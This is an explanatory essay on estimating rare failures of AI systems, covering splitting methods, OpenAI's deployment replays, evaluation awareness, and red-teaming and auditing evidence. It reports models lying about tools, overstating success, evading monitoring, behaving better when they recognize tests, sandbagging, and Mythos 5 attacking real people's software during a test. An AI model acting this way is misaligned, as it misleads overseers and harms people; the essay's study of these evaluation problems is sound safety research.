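Multilevel splitting breaks a very rare event into a chain of more common ones. An event with a probability of one in a billion might consist of nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten given the step before. A thousand samples are enough to estimate each step's probability reasonably well, although a thousand direct samples would almost never include the whole event.

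The tester needs a measure of how close each result is to a failure. For the ibuprofen assistant, this could be the recommended dose as a percentage of the maximum. The pharmacist starts with 1,000 random questions and keeps the 100 that produce the highest doses. She makes many small changes to these, rejecting any that bring the dose below the lowest of those 100, until she has 1,000 questions again. She has to accept changes at rates that preserve the questions' relative frequency in the original mix. She then repeats the process, starting by keeping the top 100. If 300 of her 1,000 questions produce doses above the maximum after four rounds, the estimated failure rate is 0.1^4 × 0.3, or 3 in 100,000.

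*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to activations, which are easier than text to change in small steps. It uses the same small models, inputs and range of probabilities as Wu and Hilton. The method measures how close activations are to producing the unwanted token by the gap between that token's number and the highest number among the other tokens. At each level, it keeps about 40% of 2,000 sets of activations, so reaching a probability of 10^-9 takes about 23 levels. It draws new activations from a heavy-tailed distribution fitted to activations from real inputs.

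Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q of a true probability p with the penalty p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, which importance sampling gives whenever it finds no failure. To avoid this, they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know outside an experiment.

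Parulekar and Liu's penalty is

∫ (from t = p to q) (t − p) / (t + ε)^α dt

The small number ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets how much more heavily underestimates are penalized than overestimates. At α = 1.5 the two errors are penalized about equally, and at α = 2 with ε = 0 the formula becomes Wu and Hilton's. The formula is a proper scoring rule, so reporting one's best estimate gives the lowest expected penalty. Weighting the results then keeps the more common events from dominating the average.

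The table gives the average penalties for models with one, two and four layers. For importance sampling, it shows the better of two versions.

| Method | Errors cost the same (α = 1.5) | Low estimates cost more (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | 17 / 51 / 28 | 670 / 20,500 / 4,550 |
| Recombined activations | 67 / 54 / 47 | 8 / 2,020 / 857 |
| Importance sampling | 225 / 443 / 380 | 83,800 / 285,000 / 279,000 |

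Splitting has the lowest error, or close to it, when high and low estimates are penalized equally. When low estimates are penalized more, the recombined activations do better because their estimates tend to be too high. Importance sampling, the best method in Wu and Hilton's comparison, is the worst here, probably in large part because its estimates of zero are now scored without adjustment. A developer deciding whether to release a model would usually worry more about low estimates, so the more accurate method on the left of the table may be the wrong choice. Splitting's advantage is also less secure than the table suggests, since it no longer consistently beat the recombined activations at α = 1.5 when Parulekar and Liu removed the events whose true probabilities were least certain.

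Splitting took 300 to 400 times as long as recombining activations, and it still depends on an assumption about the tail. Parulekar and Liu varied the assumed distribution for 12 tokens on the hardest kind of input. With their usual heavy-tailed distribution, 8% of the estimates were at least 1,000 times too low, compared with 92% with a normal distribution. They describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not a certificate of safety.

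All these activation results concern single tokens in tiny models, and a developer worried about a particular token could block it. Splitting also works on whole responses from large models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applied it to ten open-weight models, as well as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using only their responses. The paper measured closeness by how long a response was and how much it repeated itself. With 3,700 queries, it estimated that Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort would produce 20,000 tokens or more on about 3 prompts in 10,000. Random sampling with the same number of queries would have found about one such response.

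Eshra and colleagues generated prompts of about 40 tokens from random numbers, so that small changes to the numbers would change the prompts gradually. Few people write prompts like these, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Sonnet. Generating the prompts with a different small model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. The researchers therefore warn against treating the results as rates in real use. Length is also unusually convenient to measure because every response has one, and it is much less clear how to score how close a response is to sabotage.

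### Checking an estimate of something too rare to sample

Researchers usually check a method on events that are rare for the method but common enough to measure with a much larger sample. Wu and Hilton used 4.3 billion runs for this, but an event with a probability of 10^-9 occurs only about four times in that many runs. Parulekar and Liu calculate that this leaves a standard error of about 48% in the "true" value. For large models, the comparison samples are much smaller, so they can only check estimates for more common events. *Estimating Tail Risks* checked its estimates against 10,000 responses per query, but one of its estimates for Phi-4 was 5 × 10^-12. Eshra and colleagues found close agreement between splitting and random sampling in four cases, but they do not claim that splitting is accurate for rarer events.

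Repeating an estimate shows how stable it is. Yang and colleagues report the error, in orders of magnitude, that 95% of repeated runs stay within. For events rarer than one in 10 million on GPT-2, this error averaged 1.2 with 128 samples per estimate, or a factor of about 16. But in the teaspoon example, nearly every repetition gives the same wrong answer, so stability alone is weak evidence that an estimate is right. Agreement between methods that rely on different assumptions, such as importance sampling over questions and extrapolation from activations, is better evidence.

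High estimates are much easier to check than low ones. If a method estimates that a particular question has a 1 in 1,000 chance of eliciting a harmful response, the pharmacist can ask it a few thousand times. *Estimating Tail Risks* did this with the rewordings it estimated to be most harmful, and random sampling did produce harmful responses to them more quickly. An estimate of one in a billion can't be checked this way, because even a million tests without a harmful response would not rule out a rate a thousand times higher. These methods are therefore more useful for finding problems to fix than for showing that none remain.

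A developer could also plant a failure with a known frequency, for example by training a copy of the assistant to misread one rare brand name, and check whether the method estimates that frequency correctly. This would test the method on the actual model and on whole answers, though a planted failure may be easier to find than a natural one. To test extrapolation, a developer with a million scored questions could use 1,000 of them to forecast the worst score in the full million, then compare the forecast with the actual worst score. That would test the straight line over a thousandfold range, but a forecast for a billion uses would have to extend the line by another factor of a thousand.

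## How well do test results predict behavior in real use?

The bounds and forecasts above assume that test questions come from the same mix as questions in real use. Testers have to guess that mix before release. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Either problem can make correctly calculated test results misleading about real use.

### What has to link a test to real use

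Suppose the pharmacist asks the ibuprofen assistant 2,995 questions, all of which give the child's weight, and finds no excessive dose. The zero-failure bound is 0.1%. But 40% of parents' questions leave out the weight, and on 5% of those the assistant assumes a heavier child and recommends too large a dose. The failure rate in real use is therefore 2%, twenty times the bound, because the bound was calculated correctly but applies only to the kind of questions she asked.

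Kaur shows that test results alone put no upper limit on the gap between failure rates in testing and in real use. A test that finds no failures limits the failure rate on the test distribution, but the failures could all be on inputs that the test almost never samples and users nearly always send. To conclude anything about real use, the tester has to assume something about how the test distribution relates to the inputs users send.

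One such assumption is that no input is more than w times as common in real use as in the test. Let P(x) be the probability of input x in real use, Q(x) its probability in the test, and h(x) the probability that the model fails on it. Then

failure rate in use = Σ P(x) × h(x) = Σ [P(x)/Q(x)] × Q(x) × h(x) ≤ w × failure rate in the test

With w = 10, the 2,995 tests without a failure support an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate in real use. The pharmacist can't use this limit because every question in her test included a weight, and no value of w is large enough to account for questions that don't.

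She could instead assume that a small share of real questions, ε, is unlike anything in her test and that the rest has the same mix as the test. In the worst case the assistant fails on every unfamiliar question, so the upper limit on its failure rate is (1 − ε) × 0.1% + ε. If ε is 2%, the limit is about 2.1%. Ten times as many tests without a failure would lower it only to 2.01%, because the extra tests would still include no unfamiliar questions.

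Kaur also compared two public suites of harmful prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One measure of similarity used the words in the prompts, and the other used a neural network's numerical summary of their meaning. Prompts within the suites had average similarities of 0.18 and 0.19 on the two measures, compared with 0.057 and 0.055 between the suites and the real queries. On other measures of distance, the two suites were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so they don't seem to cover the same kinds of prompts either.

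This comparison leaves open whether the suites resemble real attacks. Their designers wanted prompts like those an attacker would send, and such prompts could differ greatly from ordinary questions and still be close to real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the suites with, and she considers building one more urgent than enlarging them. A similarity score is evidence that the mixes differ, but it can't be converted into a value for w or ε, so the tester can't use it to work out how wrong the failure rate will be.

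### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Running past conversations through a new model, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation, removes much of the guesswork about the mix of inputs the model will receive in real use. Williams and colleagues tried it on four releases in the company's GPT-5 series.

The researchers cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message and have the candidate model write the next reply. A grading model flags replies that show a given kind of misbehavior, and the share it flags is the forecast for that kind. After release, the researchers apply the same grading to the candidate's real conversations and compare the two rates. For the ibuprofen assistant, this replay would include misspelled questions and questions without a weight, in the proportions in which parents sent them.

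The study tracked 20 categories of misbehavior in about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Eleven were disallowed or sensitive content, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as making up search results. The sample excluded business customers, people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, and conversations with file attachments. A similar sample for the ibuprofen assistant would probably miss parents who send a photo of the bottle.

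The researchers filed a first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed a new set on April 20, 2026, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. They made the forecasts for the earlier models retrospectively.

The simulation was good at predicting whether a kind of misbehavior would become more or less common. The researchers compared it with the "challenging prompts" that OpenAI uses in its published safety reports, which are real prompts that had previously made models misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremist content. None of the models had produced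 any in response to those prompts, so the prompts could not show a change. Without these three cases, the simulation's lead shrinks to 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10.

The forecast rates were usually close to the true rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

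| Misbehavior | Previous model, in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

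The best example of what the method can predict is how often a model lies about tools. That rate more than tripled between the two models, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%.

### Where the forecasts went wrong

The simplest forecast is that every rate will stay the same as in the previous model. The simulation did better than this forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the planned statistical test found no evidence of an advantage (p = 0.66). An earlier version of the analysis slightly favored the simulation, but it gave the previous model's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, a typing error that made the no-change forecast look worse than it was.

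Many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to those of GPT-5.2, the previous model in the study, so a forecast of no change was hard to beat. The simulation came closer than that forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. Developers mostly care about the categories that change, but they don't know in advance which ones will.

The worst error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The simulation had predicted that the rate would fall steeply from the previous model's, but it tripled.

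The errors were also more often underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates. Twelve of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were too low and seven were too high. All five forecasts that were wrong by more than a factor of two were too low.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations, so any difference from its real rates had to come from the simulated environment. They then compared this replay with GPT-5.4's replay of GPT-5.2's conversations to isolate the effect of the change in what users wrote. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that their software ran the model differently from the live product, and they have since fixed this.

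I think this is only moderately reassuring about changes in what users write. The releases were a few months apart, and people used the models for similar things. A model with a major new ability could attract requests that nobody sent to its predecessor, and Williams and colleagues warn against applying their results to such a model. How people use a model also changes while it is available. Misbehavior rates typically changed more from week to week within one release than between releases, although OpenAI also altered the models' standing instructions during these periods. The researchers therefore suggest replaying only the most recent conversations.

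### Misbehavior too rare for a replay

OpenAI does not expect the simulation to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The samples for the three older models contained about 200,000 conversations each. A behavior that occurs at a rate of 1 in 200,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of that size. An assistant that answers 50,000 dosing questions a day and fails at this rate would make an error about once every four days.

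A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. To estimate the rate of failures this rare, a developer would need weighted sampling or extrapolation, both of which require additional assumptions.

A replay can also reveal kinds of misbehavior that nobody had thought to count, if someone notices them. Williams and colleagues looked for new kinds in GPT-5.4's real conversations and found none. They assumed that their automated audit would detect any new kind that appeared at least 10 times in 700,000 conversations, and that there were at most ten new kinds. If so, they had at least a 95% chance of finding every kind that affected more than about 1 reply in 35,000. There is little evidence that the audit is this sensitive. In a retrospective test on a simulated deployment, it would have caught calculator hacking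 in GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared, but this behavior was fairly common.

### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Only the developer has recent private conversations, so outside testers need a substitute. One option is WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for sharing their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Their predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. With the public data, they also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

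Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the comparison to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the predictions came within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is a wide margin for a single rate, but the rates ranged over four orders of magnitude, so the predictions could still separate common problems from rare ones. When tested on WildChat conversations, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at about the real rate, although those conversations took place years before the model existed.

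Prediction errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely tied to tool use and long tasks, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished work, as in the other categories. A few very large errors probably account for most of this average, but it makes sense that predictions were worse in these categories, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained at most two messages from the user, and 3% contained only a greeting.

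Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before replying. When Sheahan and Carroll repeated the analysis with this reasoning hidden from the grader, the average error for dishonesty and similar misbehavior rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for concealing uncertainty, which is hard to detect from a confident answer alone.

Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any misbehavior. They compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial scenarios that tempt models into serious misconduct. For the 11 models in both rankings, 53 of the 55 pairs were in the same order. This might mean that ordinary chats reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll say Petri's overall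 score might instead depend mostly on common, less serious faults, and they don't know which explanation is right. As a grader, GPT-5.4 might also favor OpenAI's models. A second grader gave nearly the same order, but it was an OpenAI model too.

### Replaying the work of coding agents

Replaying a coding agent's session is harder than replaying a chat, which requires only text. The agent reads files, runs programs and sends requests over the network, often hundreds of times in one task, and the files and websites may have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

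Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the results of the agent's commands. They gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past commands and their results, and read-only access to network services. To measure realism, they showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated continuation as the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, about what guessing would give. They had tuned the simulator's instructions against this judge over eight rounds, so a different judge might distinguish them more often.

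In a simulated replay of about 120,000 sessions from OpenAI's own staff, GPT-5.4 misbehaved at rates close to those in the original sessions. But replaying a model's own sessions is an easier test than forecasting a new model's behavior, because a new model may take different actions during the task, which leaves the simulator with fewer real results to copy.

The length of the test also matters. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after incidents with it, and turned the observed failures into new tests. The company concluded that a useful test should match the mix and length of tasks in real use.

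Outsiders are also starting to get direct measurements of how agents behave in real use. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organization Transluce. Agents seriously overstated their success in around 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in around 2%. A few hundred well-chosen test sessions would be enough to detect problems this common, so if a developer's test suite misses them, the cause is probably something other than its size.

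### When the model recognizes the test

Even a test with a perfect mix of questions may not predict real behavior if the model recognizes that it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues measured it by showing GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asking whether each came from real use or a test. The model labeled 98.9% to 100% of conventional tests as tests, depending on the kind of test. It gave the same label to 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. In its reasoning, the model mostly cited obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mislabeled were largely from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

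Recognizing a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. In tests for misbehavior, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it was in such a test in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62% to 76% of these tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. On all of these measures, the rates in simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones.

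A replayed conversation gives the candidate model a different clue that it is being tested, because another model wrote the earlier replies. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice text they did not write. They first asked models about harmless preferences, such as whether they prefer small independent games or big-budget ones. They then inserted text, presented as the model's own, that argued for the option it usually rejects, and asked whether it had written everything itself. Claude Opus 4.5 caught 9% to 35% of the insertions, depending on where they were, and never denied writing its own text.

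In a more serious test, the inserted turns showed the model already engaged in misconduct, and the researchers checked whether it would continue. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 denied writing the inserted turns in 88% of these transcripts. The researchers had no control for this figure because they could not get the model to produce such misconduct itself, so some of the 88% may reflect a readiness to disown anything bad. The clues that text was inserted could also be superficial. One software tool had added hidden formatting tags to the inserted text, and removing them changed the results substantially.

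Models asked only to continue a conversation almost never mentioned the inserted text. But Opus 4.5 often went back to its usual preference without mentioning the change. Testers who look only for open statements of suspicion would miss this.

GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations in the simulations, so the 5.1% figure doesn't show whether replays have this problem. The forecast for GPT-5.4 did use an older model's replies. In 2.7 of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 stated that it was being tested, close to the 2.2 in real use, but this counts only what it wrote in its reasoning. I suspect the problem is small when a developer replays conversations from the previous model in the same family, which probably writes in a similar style. It could be larger for outsiders who replay WildChat with another company's model.

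### Which way awareness pushes the results

A model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested, and some evidence supports this. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more.

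In a small experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

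OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Giving it the right objective and giving it a wrong one moved the results strongly in opposite directions. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the objective wrongly. Information about the objective may also explain the result for Fable 5.2, since the added line mentioned behavior as well as a test.

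A model that mistakes a real situation for a test can also be dangerous. In July 2026, during a hacking test at UK AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software belonging to real people outside the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

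Test awareness is now so common that testers can hardly avoid it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model misbehaves of its own accord. The accompanying report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

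Anthropic examined the same model's internal activity for signs that it recognized a test, even if it didn't say so. Using these readings, a judge model linked recognition of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no indication of whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell which way to adjust the results.

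### Why more tests don't remove the error

Suppose the ibuprofen assistant checks its answers more carefully when it recognizes a test. It names an excessive dose in 0.1% of test answers and 0.3% of real ones. An estimate of the real rate from n tests then has a typical error of

√(bias² + p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the failure rate in tests and the bias is the difference between the two rates, here 0.2 percentage points. With 1,000 tests, chance contributes 0.1 points and the total error is about 0.22 points. With 100,000 tests, chance contributes only 0.01 points, but the total is still 0.20. The larger test is actually more misleading, because its narrow confidence interval around 0.1% firmly excludes the true rate.

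These tests can be statistically independent, which makes the zero-failure bound valid, but only for the assistant's behavior in tests that it recognizes. The pharmacist wants to know how it behaves in real use. Kaur similarly points out that if a model adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is being tested, all the tests together can't reveal more about the model than that one strategy does.

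A cautious tester could count only the tests in which the model showed no suspicion. If the model mentions that it might be in a test in 96% of 1,000 clean tests, only about 40 remain, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to 7.2%. Even this limit is optimistic, because the model may have recognized some of the 40 as tests without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) warns that how often models mention tests may not reliably show how often they recognize them. The 40 may also be unusual in other ways, such as being shorter or easier.

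A developer can measure the bias only after release, when it has data from real use, and can then apply the result to the next model. Multiplying all of OpenAI's published forecasts for GPT-5.4 by four would have made them at least as high as the real rate in 19 of the 20 categories. The exception, calculator hacking, would have needed a factor of 21.

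## What does it prove when a deliberate search finds no failure?

Testing the ibuprofen assistant on a random sample of dosing questions gives an estimate of how often it names an excessive dose. The pharmacist could instead try to make it name one. If its answers about infant drops seem unsure, she asks harder questions about infant drops, and she drops any line of questioning that reveals no weakness. Developers call this deliberate search red teaming.

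A successful search shows that the model can fail. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this use of red teaming an "existence proof", which can reveal unforeseen problems without measuring anything. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) argues that a single verified case of a model giving usable help with a chemical weapon can justify restricting access, even if nobody knows how often the model does this.

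The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no failures doesn't imply a low risk, because red teams often miss bugs, especially when they have limited access or resources. The results also depend on who is on the team, what instructions the team gets and how many rounds it runs.

### Why the failures found don't give a rate

Suppose the pharmacist asks 200 questions and finds 12 excessive doses. That is a 6% failure rate, but she chose questions she expected to cause trouble. If all 12 failures involved photographs of foreign bottles, which parents send with one in 10,000 questions, the failure rate in real use could be below 0.01%. It could also be above 6% if she overlooked a common problem.

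To turn her 12 failures into a rate, she would need to know how likely she was to ask each question, as in importance sampling. Ecologists use a similar correction, the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which weights each case found by one divided by its chance of selection. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) recommends developing such corrections for programs that search for bugs.

A program could choose the pharmacist's questions at random from a fixed list, favoring those that resemble earlier failures, and record each question's chance of being chosen. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a betting test remains valid when questions are chosen this way, but the tester must make smaller bets when some of the chances are very small. When the pharmacist follows a hunch instead, nobody knows how likely she was to ask that exact question. Weighting cannot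 correct for the questions she would never have thought of, because they had no chance of being asked.

Software testers have the same problem with fuzzing, in which a program tries huge numbers of inputs and often builds on the ones that reached new parts of the code. *STADS* (2018) found that building on earlier inputs biased an estimate of how much of the code the search had covered, although the bias shrank over 48 hours. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites earlier work showing that existing methods significantly underestimate the risk from undiscovered bugs.

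### When someone wants the model to fail

Suppose a certain wording makes the assistant give a dangerous answer half the time, but only one ordinary question in a billion uses it. At 50,000 questions a day, the wording would come up about once in 55 years. An attacker who discovers it can use it repeatedly and share it with others. The risk from attackers depends on how much effort it takes to find such a wording, and its frequency in ordinary use is a poor guide to that effort.

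Repetition also helps an attacker. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that an attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison of two attack methods with reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The 89% rate was based on the best of 392 responses to each request and the 31% rate on a single response, so the comparison doesn't show which method was better.

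An average compliance rate doesn't show how much an attacker would gain by repeating a request. Two assistants could each comply with 1% of harmful requests, one because it has a 1% chance of complying on every attempt, and the other because it always complies with one request in 100 and never with the rest. An attacker who wants one particular answer and can try 392 times has a 98% chance of getting it from the first assistant and a 1% chance from the second.

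A red team's success rate depends on the model and, according to *The Illusion of Evaluation*, on the attacker's knowledge, capabilities, strategy and number of interactions. The results are therefore evidence about the particular search the team ran. If a team finds nothing in 40 hours, that is some evidence that attackers with similar skills, access and time would also fail, but much weaker evidence that an attacker with a year would.

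### What a failed search is worth

Developers cite searches that found no failure as evidence of safety. *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026) lists four general claims Anthropic made against the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. One is that the company's alignment assessment found no evidence of danger.

Kaur weighs a search that finds no failure with the same likelihood ratio she uses for fixed test sets, but replaces the two failure rates with the probabilities that the search finds a failure in an unsafe model and in an acceptable one. She measures the evidence in bits. Each bit halves the odds that the model is unsafe, and bits from independent searches add.

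Suppose a red-team campaign finds a failure in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. It then finds nothing in 10% of unsafe models and 90% of acceptable ones, so finding nothing divides the odds that a model is unsafe by nine, which is 3.17 bits of evidence. Someone who thought the model had a 50% chance of being unsafe should now put it at 10%. A fixed test set would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to give equally strong evidence that the failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%.

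Now suppose the campaign finds a failure in 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, which could happen if the pharmacist pressed every assistant until it said something she could object to. Finding nothing then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.15, or two-thirds, which is only 0.58 bits of evidence that the model is acceptable. Five such campaigns provide 2.92 bits in total, less than one campaign of the more discriminating kind.

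| Search that finds nothing | Success against unsafe models | Success against acceptable models | Evidence | Chance the model is unsafe, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 fixed prompts | 0.1% per prompt | 0.05% per prompt | 0.38 bits | 44% |
| 1 campaign | 90% | 10% | 3.17 bits | 10% |
| 5 campaigns | 90% | 85% | 2.92 bits | 12% |
| 5 campaigns | 90% | 10% | 15.85 bits | 0.002% |

Kaur chose these rates for illustration and did not measure them. They show why a red team's record of successful attacks is little help in interpreting its failures. If a team succeeds against 90% of safe models and 90% of unsafe ones, a failed campaign is no evidence that the model is safe.

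### Why a whole campaign is one trial

The pharmacist may ask 100 questions in a campaign, but Kaur counts the campaign as one trial. Each question depends on the answers to earlier ones, so a single wrong idea about where the assistant is weak can waste all 100. A second trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed and no shared notes. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse her method in their own favor by counting each question as a trial.

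The zero-failure bound depends heavily on the number of independent trials. At 95% confidence, it is 3% after 100 trials without a failure, but 95% after only one. If five search campaigns each count as one trial and none finds a failure, the bound is 45%. That bound applies to the chance that another campaign of the same kind would find a failure, not to the failure rate in ordinary use.

Even separate campaigns may share a blind spot. Suppose each campaign misses 10% of unsafe models, and half of those misses are faults that no campaign of this kind would ever find, perhaps because nobody on any team speaks Polish. Five campaigns that find nothing then reduce the odds that the model is unsafe about twelvefold, not the 59,000-fold implied by the last row of the table. One campaign alone reduces them ninefold, so the other four add very little.

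### Testing the search on models with known faults

Testers can't measure how good a search is using only the model under test, because nobody knows whether that model is unsafe. They need a positive control, a reference model known to have the fault, to estimate how often the search would find it, and acceptable models to estimate how often it raises a false alarm. Anthropic used both when it tested a lighter version of its pre-release audit on three models it had trained to sabotage its work and two benign ones, without telling the auditor which were which. Kaur notes that developers routinely build reference models but almost never report how often their searches succeed against them.

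In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), Egler, Schulman and Carlini measured the detection and false-alarm rates of an AI agent that checks whether a customer has retrained a model for harmful purposes. They ran 20 independent audits on each of eight harmful and five benign models. With all its tools, including access to the training data, the agent detected 56.2% of the harmful cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%. When it could only question the models, it detected 1.4% at the same false-alarm rate.

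Under Kaur's formula, a clean audit with all the tools provides about 1.2 bits of evidence, which would lower a 50% suspicion to 31%. A clean audit based only on questions provides less than 0.01 bits. The 1% false-alarm rate is imprecise because it comes from only 100 audits of benign models, but a rate of 5% would raise the 31% only to 32%.

The success rate also depends on the fault. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as favoring a particular country's interests, and not to admit to it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about the behavior after each investigation. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. With ordinary chat, the agent found an excessive concern for animal welfare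 in 60 of 64 investigations, but a tendency to defer to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. Average success across tools also ranged from 22.2% to 51.3%, depending on how the researchers had trained the models.

All 56 models had a planted fault, so these results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, which would make a search that finds nothing look more reassuring than it is. Such a search would also look too reassuring if the reference model behaves normally during the search but the real target detects that it is being tested and hides the fault.

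Human teams are harder to evaluate because, as *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out, auditors vary in skill and can't repeat an exercise once they know the answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes an exercise led by UK AISI in which a team had 160 person-hours to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming. The team missed one of the two underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three benign ones. The researchers say that one team and ten models, including those from a practice round, are too few to estimate a detection rate.

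### Betting that the model has a weak spot

Zhou and colleagues offer a different kind of guarantee for adaptive searches. They define a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a stated share of use and on which the model performs below a stated standard. The auditor bets against the hypothesis that the model has no such group. In each round she picks a group, draws an input from it at random and scores the model's answer.

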